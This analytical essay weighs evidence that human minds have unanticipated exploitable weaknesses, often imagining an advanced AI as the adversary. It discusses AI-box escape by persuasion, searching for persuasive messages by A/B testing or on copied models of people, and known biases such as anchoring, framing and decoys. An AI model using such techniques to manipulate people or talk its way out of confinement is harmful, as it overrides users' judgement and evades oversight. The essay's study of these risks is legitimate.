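# Does the human mind have exploitable weaknesses that no one has anticipated? The evidence

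## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Psychologists have catalogued many ways in which human perception and judgement go wrong. Some writers claim that the mind also has weaknesses nobody has discovered yet, and that a capable enough adversary could find them and use them to steer people. They usually imagine that adversary as an advanced AI system, but an advertiser or a government with enough data and patience would also fit the claim.

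Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026), a typical recent statement of the claim, suggests that persuasion may be as poorly explored as Go and software were. People had played the board game Go for some 2,500 years when, in 2016, the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake but that turned out to be strong. In software, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos found, within weeks, security flaws that had sat in widely used programs for ten to twenty years. People dispute whether the comparison holds, but its vocabulary comes from computer security, where the terms have fairly exact meanings.

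### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) defines a vulnerability as a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose and profit from. He gives examples from tax law. A typo in a 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. This was a bug but not a vulnerability, because no taxpayer could use it to pay less. The gap between national tax laws that let technology companies shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to tax havens was a vulnerability. Several of the definitions in the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, are a little wider and also include weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident.

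Brooklyn College's *Information Security* notes define an exploit as the tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Several exploits can use the same vulnerability. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack* entry defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. The software company Red Hat warns that "zero-day" has no strict definition, since some people use it for any flaw that lacks a patch and others for a flaw that nobody has made public. The difference is often small for software, because publishing a flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it. But telling people about a flaw in their own judgement may do little to repair it, so the difference is large for minds, and only the second meaning, a flaw nobody has made public, applies well to them.

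### How the words came to be applied to minds

*The history of the semantic hacking project* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) traces the borrowing to Martin Libicki, who in 1994 divided attacks on computer networks into physical attacks on the hardware, syntactic attacks on the way the system functions, and semantic attacks, which mislead whoever relies on the system to make decisions. *Semantic Attacks* (Schneier, 2000) adopted this scheme and predicted that semantic attacks would be the next wave. A team at Dartmouth College studied them from 2001 to 2003 and gave them the name still in use, cognitive hacking. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) defines a cognitive attack as one that succeeds only if human users change their behaviour.

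Their lead example is a hoax from August 2000. A 23-year-old man posted a fake press release saying that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that its reported earnings were false and that regulators were investigating it. Business news services repeated the release without checking it. The shares fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped, then recovered by the end of the day to within a few per cent of their opening price.

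This hoax may not have used any flaw in the mind. Investors trusted a newswire that was usually right, and most of them would probably defend that habit after thinking it over. They reasoned from false information much as anyone would. The early literature on cognitive hacking is mostly about this sort of deception, whereas more recent writing is about the mental processes themselves. Schneier's 2021 essay describes the brain as a system that evolved for small family groups in East Africa, relies on shortcuts, and is therefore open to manipulation. An online catalogue, the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, lists vulnerabilities and exploits of humans, animals and machines. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, praises a scheme by K. Melton that splits the mind into layers like those of a computer, though one reader commented that comparing brains to computers tends to cause confusion.

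Ginis and Klein, in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, endorse the comparison between minds and software but say it fails in one respect, because human cognition has no specification. Engineers can tell when someone has made software do something other than its intended function. Without a specification for the mind, it is hard to say where legitimate persuasion stops and exploitation starts.

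One repair is to let the person set the standard. A weakness is then a systematic way in which perception, judgement or motivation departs from what the person would endorse on reflection, and an exploit is an input that uses a weakness to produce an outcome chosen by someone else. This excludes easy cases such as armed robbery. Most people would hand over a wallet to a robber with a gun however long they reflected, so the robber has found no weakness in their judgement. However, it is hard to observe what a person would endorse on reflection. Ginis and Klein point out that people whose beliefs have shifted typically build a justification afterwards, if they notice the shift at all, so asking them whether they approve of a new belief may not show whether it meets the standard.

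An exploit is unanticipated if no researcher or practitioner had described it or predicted that it would work before someone found it. The definition includes practitioners because salesmen and confidence tricksters know tricks that never appear in journals, and a psychologist who rediscovers one of them has not found anything unanticipated.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that the mind has undiscovered exploits may mean any of the following:

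- The weak claim: some usable weaknesses of human cognition remain undiscovered.
- The middle claim: an adversary who searched well could use undiscovered weaknesses to move people further than any known method does.
- The strong claim: some inputs would reliably make most people act against a firm and considered resolve.

Much of the disagreement on this subject comes from switching between these claims. The weak claim is only that an unanticipated weakness exists, and finding one new trick, however feeble, is enough to show that it was true before the discovery. It would be surprising if psychology had already found every such weakness, so the weak claim is easy to accept. The middle claim is a comparison, so supporting it requires knowing how far the best known methods move people and then showing that something moves them further. If researchers found a new trick every year and each worked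 about as well as flattery, their discoveries would support the weak claim but not the middle one.

The gap between the middle claim and the strong claim is just as large. If the most persuasive known message shifted opinion on some policy by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a machine found one that shifted it by 15 (both numbers are invented), the result would be dramatic. It would confirm the middle claim if the message worked through a weakness nobody knew about. But most people don't hold firm opinions about most policies, so the result would not show whether anything could make a recovering alcoholic drink, or a guard open a door that he has decided to keep shut.

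### What exactly is new

A new weakness is an error that nobody had described before, such as a visual illusion when somebody first draws it. Two other things are easily mistaken for new weaknesses, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Clickbait is a new way of exploiting a weakness that people already knew about. Quillette presents it as a recent discovery, noting that the economist George Loewenstein theorised about the pull of curiosity in 1994 but that headlines like "You Won't Believe What Happens Next" only became systematic in 2013, when the website Upworthy began large-scale A/B testing (showing rival versions to different groups of readers and keeping whichever does better). The testers found the new wording by trial, but storytellers had relied on curiosity long before Loewenstein wrote about it. The case therefore shows that searching can find new ways to exploit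 known weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence that unknown weaknesses exist.

Other cases involve a known method used on a larger scale. Thompson and Guillory describe three people who in 1999 bought shares in the defunct company NEI Webworld for between 5 and 17 cents. They then posted more than 500 messages on internet boards, under many names, saying that a buyout was near. The price reached $15 within a day, and they made $364,000. Talking up a share one owns is an old fraud, but the message boards let three people pose as many. Using a known method on a larger scale can do great harm and even produce effects nobody has seen before, so it matters to anyone worried about manipulation. But it can also exceed every earlier result without exploiting any undiscovered weakness.

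### The five measures, and an illusion that scores oddly on them

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and a few terms come up often in them. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and usually adequate answer, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A bias is an error that consistently goes in the same direction, so it does not average out. An effect size is how much difference a treatment makes, as distinct from how sure the researchers are that it makes any. A percentage point (pp) measures the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40 to 44 per cent is 4 pp. It also measures shifts on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data, which stops researchers from picking whichever analysis came out best. A replication repeats a study on new participants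 to see whether the result recurs.

Effect size alone is a poor measure of how useful a weakness would be to an adversary. Five measures together are more informative: size, reliability, aim (whether the adversary picks the outcome), durability, and whether anyone foresaw the effect. The Müller-Lyer illusion, which dates from 1889, shows why they should be assessed separately. In the illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at their ends, and the line whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads looks shorter than the line whose fins splay outwards.

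Researchers can measure the size of the illusion by asking people to adjust one line until it looks as long as the other. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) had thirty volunteers do this with a mouse, and the remaining difference in length measured the illusion. Another method is to make the lines unequal and count mistakes. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, when the real difference was between 28 and 36 per cent, people without special training still chose wrongly 13 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for visual experts. Some of those mistakes must be slips, but a difference of about a third is normally easy to see, so the illusion is large for a laboratory effect.

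The illusion is also reliable. Jastrzębowska and colleagues note that people who take illusion tests twice usually get similar scores. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for image-recognition programs, reports that the illusion appears across species, including fish. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) re-examined the idea, taught in textbooks for decades, that the illusion depends on growing up among right-angled buildings. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that this idea has not held up, though other researchers still argue that culture plays a large role in how people see.

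An effect can be durable in some ways and not in others. Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* entry notes that the lines still look unequal to a person who knows they are equal. The illusion does fade with practice, and the thesis *Stimulus Determinants of the M-L Illusion and Its Decrement* studies that decline. It also has no lasting effect, since anyone who covers the fins sees the lines correctly again.

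Whether a weakness counts as unanticipated depends on the date. The illusion was new in 1889 but is familiar now, even though, according to *MindSet*, there is still no agreed explanation of it. A practitioner can use an effect without knowing why it works, so a known effect with an unknown cause does not count as unanticipated.

The illusion is weak as an exploit because it offers little aim. Whoever draws the fins decides which line looks longer, but controls nothing beyond that. Perhaps a designer could make a box look taller on a shelf. But nobody knows how to turn a misjudged line into a changed vote or an emptied bank account, and anyone who cares about the true length can measure it. The Emulex hoax has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The hoaxer chose the company and the direction in which its price would move, and the effect was huge, but it was over by the evening,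 and false rumours about shares are as old as share trading. An exploit that supported the strong claim would need to do well on size, reliability and aim together.

Knowing one weakness may not help much in finding the next. Jastrzębowska and colleagues tested thirty people on thirteen illusions and found no significant correlations between them, so a person who is very susceptible to one illusion may be barely susceptible to another. The sample was small, but earlier studies had also found only weak links between illusions.

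### Reasoning about what nobody has found

No one can inspect an undiscovered exploit, which makes the subject sound closed to evidence. It isn't, but one has to ask the right question of each finding: how likely was it if undiscovered exploits exist, and how likely if they do not? In the usual notation, with H for the claim and E for the finding,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

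If a finding is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, it isn't evidence for the claim, however striking it is. Upworthy's headlines are slight evidence for the weak claim, because new tricks should turn up from time to time if many remain unfound. They are almost no evidence for the strong claim, because website owners would have found ways to win more clicks whether or not some input can break a firm resolve. Similarly, if loosely run experiments report new ways of swaying people about as often when there is no effect as when there is one, another such report is almost no evidence of an effect. Preregistration and replication make reports stronger evidence by making false alarms rarer.

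A failed search lowers the odds that an exploit exists. Let s be the probability that the search would have found an exploit if one existed. The search fails with probability 1 − s if an exploit exists and, ignoring false alarms, with probability 1 if none does, so failure multiplies the odds by 1 − s. Someone who starts at even odds should drop to about 9 per cent after a search with s = 0.9 fails, but only to about 49 per cent if s was 0.05.

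Counting attempts can easily overestimate s. Quillette mentions a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that went unnoticed for sixteen years although automated testing tools had hit it five million times. The tools were presumably repeating the same few kinds of test, with the same blind spot, since the flaw would almost certainly not have survived five million independent chances to notice it. Advertising raises a similar worry. Firms have run enormous numbers of tests, but mostly of short messages and mostly for clicks and sales, so the results are little evidence of what a month of daily conversation could do.

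Secrecy lowers s further, since a person who has been exploited may not know it and whoever did it has reason to keep quiet. But secrecy can't be used to explain away every failed search. Someone who always assumes that the successes are hidden has set s to zero, and no failed search could then count against their view.

The value of s also depends on which of the three claims is being tested. An input that worked on at least half of all people would be hard to miss once anyone tried it, because the chance that ten randomly chosen people would all resist it is less than one in a thousand. An input that works on one person in two hundred could go unnoticed in all but the largest trials. Failed searches therefore count most against the strong claim and least against the weak one, but they only cover inputs that someone has tried, or inputs similar enough to those.

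## Theoretical arguments that undiscovered exploits exist, and the replies

Where nobody has tried anything similar, believers in undiscovered exploits have to argue from the nature of the mind. Their four main arguments rest on the limits of human foresight, evolution, a theorem about classifiers, and similarities between brains and software.

### What nobody can rule out

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot predict precisely what it can and cannot do. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over.

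An agent that surprises people is usually more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. But Yudkowsky notes that an agent could be less capable than a person overall and still surprise people, because it searches a part of the space of possible strategies that they handle badly. For example, a system that tests millions of messages could find an effective one that no psychologist would have thought of, without understanding people.

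Some domains are too small for surprises. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A domain is called rich when its best strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search through, and when its known rules don't let people prove that a given outcome is out of reach. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a rich domain, people cannot set a limit on what a better searcher will find.
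2. The human brain is a rich domain, because nobody knows its rules well enough to prove what an input cannot do to it.
3. Therefore nobody can set a limit on what a better searcher could find to do to a human brain.

In a strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who would understand cooling a hot room with river water but would not see why the device in the sketch would work. If some exploits of the mind are like this, a psychologist could read the full text of one and still expect it to fail.

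Computer security has some real cases of this kind. Nassi and colleagues, in *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (2023), recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light of a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. The phone's power use varied slightly with the key, and the light varied with the power use. Even a camera that takes only 60 frames a second could catch this, because its shutter reads each frame line by line and so samples the light much more often. Most people would have called the attack impossible because they had never thought about these effects.

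People would be just as unable to set a limit if the brain had no undiscovered exploits, so by the odds formula their inability should hardly change anyone's estimate. It is only a reason for a sceptic not to start at nearly zero. Proponents of the argument also accept that some limits, such as the speed of light, hold however clever the searcher is. Whether the brain has limits of that sort is an open question, and the argument shows only that nobody has proved any.

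The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* and answers that each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last and that at some point they will pass human intelligence. He may well be right, but a more intelligent AI searching for exploits would still need something to learn from. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of a hundred words. Nobody could test a noticeable share of them, so the AI would have to know enough about people to tell in advance which strings are worth trying.

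It is hard to say how much of that knowledge has already been recorded. Centuries of letters, novels, sermons and sales manuals show how people respond to words, and a better reader might learn more from them than any human has. Pinker's objection is therefore a reason to expect the search to be harder, but it doesn't show that the search must fail.

### Minds have no security guarantee

A sharper version of the argument borrows the concept of a security condition from engineers, who can sometimes prove that a program will never write to a protected part of memory. Human minds fail every day to meet what might be the corresponding conditions for a mind, which are that it never accepts an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow, that it never gets into a state in which it harms itself or others, or that its mistakes are individual noise, so that no bad idea spreads from one person to the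 next.

On this view, a stubborn person could not resist persuasion just by refusing, because an adversary with a detailed model of their brain would plan around the stubbornness. A man who is proud that nobody can talk him into anything might decide it is safe to talk to the adversary for hours, which could be what the adversary wanted him to believe. Even a security proof can fail if it rests on a false assumption about the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells, including cells it has no permission to change.

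These failures are real, but most of them are familiar. Fallacies, self-harm and rumours show that the mind has weaknesses everyone knows about, but they are not evidence for the claim at issue, which is that it also has undiscovered ones.

The conditions are also extremely demanding. A single lapse breaks a rule that begins with "never", so we can infer little about any particular resolve from the fact that people break such rules. A guard may believe false rumours and regularly fall for bad arguments, but there may still be no sequence of words that would make him open a door he has decided to keep shut. Almost the only direct tests of that question are the AI-box experiments, role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

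### The argument from evolution

Writers who speak of "zero days" in the brain mostly argue instead from how it evolved. The brain evolved one modification at a time, with no designer to check how the modifications would interact, and people now live in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. It should therefore respond badly to some inputs that our ancestors never met, and automated trial and error on enough people should find them. The same reasoning would apply to any evolved species, including aliens. No species would be likely to map its own flaws until it could record the behaviour of millions of its members at once, as social media companies now do with people.

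This trial and error usually means a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a form of A/B testing that shifts more of the audience to the versions that are doing better while still occasionally trying the others. It needs no theory of why a version works, so it can find inputs that no theorist would have proposed. But it improves only the quantity someone has chosen to measure, and even the advertisers with the most data still target people rather poorly.

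The example proponents stress most is using ridiculous people to discredit an idea. If only cranks voice a suspicion in public, others will avoid it for fear of losing status. This may be an effective way to steer what people are willing to think about, but guilt by association is ancient, so it does not count as unanticipated.

The best reply is that people have been trying to manipulate each other for as long as they have had language, so resistance to manipulation has had time to evolve. Sperber and colleagues make this argument in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners had no defence, listening would have harmed them more than it helped, and they would have stopped. Speakers would then have had no reason to talk. Since people still talk and listen, listeners must have ways of sorting good information from bad. Sperber and colleagues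 describe two. Listeners check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which children of three or four already prefer informants who have been accurate or kind.

Mercier, one of the co-authors, extends this in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than most psychologists have supposed. He compares communication to diet. A koala eats little but eucalyptus and needs few defences against strange food, while rats and humans eat almost anything and have to be both more open and more careful. He thinks people likewise became open to a wide range of messages only as they acquired the means to check them. If those checks break down, Mercier expects people to fall back on an older, more conservative setting in which they reject what they hear. An adversary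 who disabled the checks would then make the victim harder to persuade, whereas in many software attacks a crash gives the attacker control.

Selection has presumably worked on persuaders too. A talent for winning allies and mates must have aided reproduction for far longer than a talent for algebra could have. Humans may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics. If so, machines that overtake people at mathematics won't necessarily overtake them by as much at persuasion. This matters for the middle claim because an undiscovered exploit would have to beat skilled human persuasion, among other things.

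However, vigilance evolved against opponents with human limits. A liar in a small group had one face, one voice and a reputation, and he needed sleep. The NEI Webworld fraudsters used many false names to get round the check of seeing whether several people agree. Vigilance as Sperber and colleagues describe it is also a defence against false claims, and some inputs, such as visual illusions or a feed that is hard to put down, contain no claims. Cues too faint to notice could also get round it, although many of the studies that reported such priming effects later failed to replicate.

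This reply weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. An organ with the brain's history very likely still has flaws that nobody has described. But the reply undermines the assumption that many of them involve the kinds of deception people have tried on each other for thousands of years. They are more likely to involve new kinds of input.

### The theorem about adversarial examples

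An adversarial example is an input with a small change, found by deliberate search, that makes a system misclassify it. In a well-known case, changes too faint for people to see make an image-recognition program label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Engineers have proposed many defences, but attackers have quickly broken most of them. This led Shafahi and colleagues (2018) to ask, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, whether any defence could work, and they proved that for some problems none can. If the brain is also a classifier with very many inputs, the theorem might seem to guarantee that small, well-chosen changes can fool it too.

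The simplest version of the theorem represents each possible input as a point on a sphere in n-dimensional space, where n is the number of values needed to describe the input (for a picture, roughly the number of pixels). A classifier divides the sphere into regions and gives each region a label. Take a class c whose label covers no more than half of the sphere, and draw a random member of that class. The probability that the classifier either mislabels it already or would change its label after a move of length at most ε is at least

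1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here ε is an angle in radians. V is the class's highest density divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the whole sphere, so a larger V means the class is more bunched together.

The proof uses the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. The points not labelled c make up at least half of the sphere, so expanding that region by ε in every direction covers nearly the whole sphere. Very little of the sphere is left for points that are labelled c and are more than ε from every point with a different label.

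Suppose that two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, so that V = 2, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. Let ε be 0.1, or just under 6 degrees. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and each class occupies an arc of length π. Only the points within 0.1 of either end of the arc are close to the boundary, and they make up 0.2/π, or about 6 per cent, of the class. The formula gives 1 − 1.25, which is negative, so it guarantees nothing. In 1,001 dimensions the exponential term shrinks to e^(−5) and the formula gives 1 − 0.008. At least 99 per cent of the points then lie within 0.1 of the boundary, although two randomly chosen points are typically about 1.57 apart.

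The result depends heavily on V. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static, so V could be extremely large. If V grew by as little as half a per cent with each added dimension, it would cancel the exponential term in this example and the guarantee would never improve. Shafahi and colleagues recognised this problem. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits, which adds dimensions but no content, and found that this did not make the digits fundamentally easier to attack. The complexity of the images mattered more than the number of pixels. Nobody knows the value of V for the scenes and sentences that people encounter.

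Under the theorem, an attack also succeeds whenever the label changes, even if the new label is correct. In the worked example the classifier is perfect, so a point that crosses the boundary does belong to the other class. Researchers avoid this problem with image-recognition programs by keeping ε so small that a human viewer would still see a panda. When the classifier is a human viewer, they need another standard for judging whether the new label is wrong. The natural candidate is what the person would endorse on reflection, but the theorem does not model reflection.

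The proof also assumes a fixed division of the sphere, but a person may judge the same picture differently on a second look, so an attacker would need a change that works across most of the states the person might be in. The theorem shows that a fooling input exists but gives no way to find it. An attacker can calculate from a neural network's internals which small change will do the most damage, but nobody can do this with a living brain. The theorem also guarantees only that the label changes, so the attacker may not get to choose the new one. On its own, the theorem makes it plausible that perception has undiscovered errors close to ordinary inputs, but it has very little to do with persuasion.

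### The likeness to software

The comparison between minds and programs does more work than any other argument in this debate. Its clearest statement is in the essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, which treats hacking as a way of looking at things. Users think of a computer in terms of passwords and permissions, but the machine contains only bits, and a hacker asks what else those bits could do. Set out formally, the argument is this:

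1. People describe a complex system in convenient terms that do not apply to its parts.
2. Someone who works on the parts directly can make the system do things that the description seems to rule out, unless a designer has carefully closed off every route.
3. The mind is such a system, and no designer has closed off anything.
4. Therefore the mind has routes of this kind.

The essay draws examples from outside computing. A hotel burglar avoided an office's guarded door by cutting through the plasterboard from the suite next door. Intruders rely on guards in effect following a rule such as "if the visitor has a laminated badge, let him in". Stage magicians exploit limited attention, the assumption that an object which looks whole and continuous is so, and the audience's belief that nobody would take so much trouble over a trick. Houdini once made a piece of chalk seem to float and write out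 a phrase that Sir Arthur Conan Doyle had just written in secret. He had altered the room and learned a code for passing the phrase to an assistant, who moved a hidden magnet behind the slate. Houdini told Doyle that it was a trick, but Doyle did not believe him.

Doyle's case is good evidence that an intelligent man can go badly wrong when somebody makes an unreasonable effort to deceive him, but it does little to show that the mind has unknown weaknesses. The essay quotes the magician Teller, who insists that there is no safe full of magic secrets and that every method is a small variation on something people already understand from everyday life. If he is right, magicians mostly work hard at exploiting known weaknesses.

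Some ways of changing a person's resolve may also be unavailable to someone who can only talk. A resolve surely consists of nerve cells, none of which contains a resolve, and a surgeon or a drug can act on those cells directly. Speech has to go through the listener's hearing and understanding, and the argument does not show that it can produce every brain state.

The most serious objection is that finding exploits takes repeated attempts, which are harder to make on a person than on a program. Someone attacking a program can make a thousand copies, crash each of them, restart them and try again on a private machine without the vendor's knowledge. Nobody can copy a person or reset him after a failed attempt. He remembers it, and he may get suspicious, warn his friends or walk away.

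Feedback from people is also noisy and slow to collect. If one message persuades 5 per cent of those who see it and an improved version persuades 5.5 per cent, an adversary would need to test each version on about 31,000 people to detect the difference reliably. If each trial were a ten-minute conversation, the comparison would take over 10,000 hours of people's time, whereas one run is often enough to show whether an attack on a program works. AI models learn about people mostly from what people have written, which may teach them to predict behaviour without giving them much practice at changing it.

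Noise hides small improvements in a message's success rate, but testing a couple of dozen people would be enough to reveal a rise from 5 per cent to 60. Finding such a message is harder. A searcher who can see partial progress can do it quickly. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* illustrates this with a flaw in master-key locks that lets an attacker work out the key one cut at a time, like a password that can be guessed letter by letter. For a six-letter password, this reduces nearly 309 million possibilities to at most 156 guesses. If exploits of the mind have weaker versions that work a little, an adversary could improve on those step by step, though each step would require testing many people. If exploits work completely or not at all, an adversary could find them only through luck or theory.

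Some critics go further and argue that reliable control is impossible because the brain is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. This seems too strong. Anyone can balance a broomstick on one hand without being able to predict where it will be in a minute, because small corrections made in time are enough. A persuader can correct in the same way during a live conversation but not with a single fixed message, so the objection has more force against exploits that rely on one.

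Believers in the analogy have two answers to the problem of scarce feedback. One is that people are similar enough that a discovery made on one person will often work on others, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. But a person's susceptibility to one illusion is a poor guide to how other illusions will affect them, so an adversary would still have plenty to learn about each target.

The other answer is that an adversary could practise on a model of people instead of real people. Chatbot companies hold enormous numbers of conversations, including some in which users say the program has changed their minds. An adversary could train a model on these records, then copy, reset and test it as freely as any other program, which would remove much of the advantage that minds have over software. But a model is most reliable near its training data, and an unanticipated exploit may well lie far from that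 data. A search of the model for extreme responses may find flaws that no human shares. The adversary would still have to test the best candidates on real people, but would have far fewer to test.

### How far each argument reaches

All four arguments favour the weak claim to some degree, and the evolutionary argument alone makes it very likely. The theorem adds some support in the case of perception, if its assumptions about density hold.

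The middle claim is harder to support because it requires undiscovered weaknesses to be stronger than the known ones or easier to combine. The evolutionary argument doesn't imply this. If anything, it suggests the reverse, since large and common weaknesses are the easiest to find, and salesmen, preachers and swindlers should have found most of those within their reach over thousands of years. The argument from uncontainability supports the middle claim only as a possibility that nobody can exclude. To think it probable, one must also believe that an adversary can get enough feedback from people or from a good model of them.

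Only the software analogy, if it held fully, would establish the strong claim that some inputs would defeat almost anyone. An exploit for a program works on every copy of that version, however determined the owner is to resist it. For minds to be like this, people would have to be nearly as alike as copies of a program, and words alone would have to be able to bypass a firm resolve. Those two assumptions are the most doubtful parts of the analogy.

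## Laboratory experiments on errors of judgement

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to find out where human judgement reliably goes wrong. Their results are the best evidence on how similar people's errors are, and on how strongly information that should be irrelevant can affect their judgements.

Psychologists call this research the heuristics-and-biases programme. Its experiments follow two designs. In one, researchers compare people's answers with a norm, such as a fact or a rule of probability. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, gives the example of asking whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people wrongly choose the first, apparently because words that start with R come to mind more easily. In the other design, researchers split people into groups at random, change a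 detail that shouldn't matter for some of them, and see whether the groups answer differently. This design is closer to what an adversary would want, since whoever controls the detail can choose the direction of the error. In both designs the error has to be systematic, because nobody can plan around random mistakes.

Most of these studies report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If d is 0.2, a random member of the group with the higher average scores higher than a random member of the other about 56 per cent of the time. This rises to 66 per cent when d is 0.6 and 92 per cent when d is 2.

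### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

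Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measured anchoring more systematically by asking 156 students at Berkeley about fifteen quantities. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of these questions in the first Many Labs project. In that project, 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all, did the same short tasks in a web browser. Anchoring appeared in every group. The effect ranged from d = 1.17 for the distance between San Francisco and New York to d = 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States. The average in the 1995 study was 0.93, but that study used a different design, so the increase may mean little.

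These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, though part of them may be ordinary inference. The Many Labs version gave participants the anchor as information about the quantity, and a person who has no idea how many babies are born in a day is right to use whatever information is available. This doesn't explain the effect of the wheel, because its number appeared to be random.

Knowledge should reduce the effect, because someone who knows the height of Everest doesn't need to guess it. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge explain why the effect varied between groups. Professional experience seems to help less. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents value a real house after reading documents that gave different asking prices. The agents' valuations followed the asking price almost as closely as students' did, although the agents denied using it.

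### Framing

In the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads the same options described in terms of deaths, so the first programme means that 400 people will die. In the original study, 72 per cent chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 22 per cent chose it when it was described in terms of deaths.

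The effect replicated in Many Labs at about half its original size (d = 0.60, compared with 1.13). This corresponds to a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two versions, compared with 50 in 1981. If nobody reacts in the opposite direction, about seven in ten people would choose the same programme whichever version they read.

Some of the remaining framing effect may come from an ambiguity. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and Mandel (2014) found that the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". Other researchers have since reported framing effects that persist after such clarifications, so the question is still open.

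Changing a single verb in a question can shift people's answers more than the disease problem does. People are much more willing to say that their country should not allow speeches against democracy than to say that it should forbid them, and in Many Labs the difference was d = 1.96. A pollster who wanted a particular headline could use this effect. But it has been known since 1941, and it may change people's answers without changing what they want.

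### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had been a student activist, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. As Yudkowsky recounts, 89 per cent of 88 undergraduates thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

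A second experiment, this time with real money, ruled out the possibility that the students had simply taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Each of 125 students picked a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be the better bet, but 65 per cent chose it, presumably because it has more green in it. The mistake cost a student only about $1.10 on average, since the chance of winning is about 12.5 per cent with the short sequence and 8 per cent with the long one.

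Expertise gave little protection against the error. One group of professional forecasters rated a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more probable than another group rated the break alone. Changing the wording of the question helped a good deal more. When Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share of people making the error fell from a large majority to about a fifth.

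An insurer could make money from the same tendency. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while others in the group offered only $7.44 to cover the entire trip. A vivid detail apparently made the narrower policy seem more valuable.

### The decoy effect

Suppose a shop sells a cheap, mediocre beer and a good, expensive one. It then adds a third that costs as much as the good one but is slightly worse. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that adding such a decoy drew people towards the option that clearly beat it. The seller can choose which product gets a decoy, and so which product the effect favours.

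Of the four findings, this one has generalised least well. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found the effect when numbers described every feature of the products, but typically not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn (2014) failed to produce it in most of several dozen attempts. Huber and his co-authors replied that a decoy works only on people who notice that it is inferior and who have no strong preference to begin with. The effect may well be real under those conditions, but they make it much less useful to an adversary, who would most like to influence people with strong preferences.

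### Priming by incidental cues

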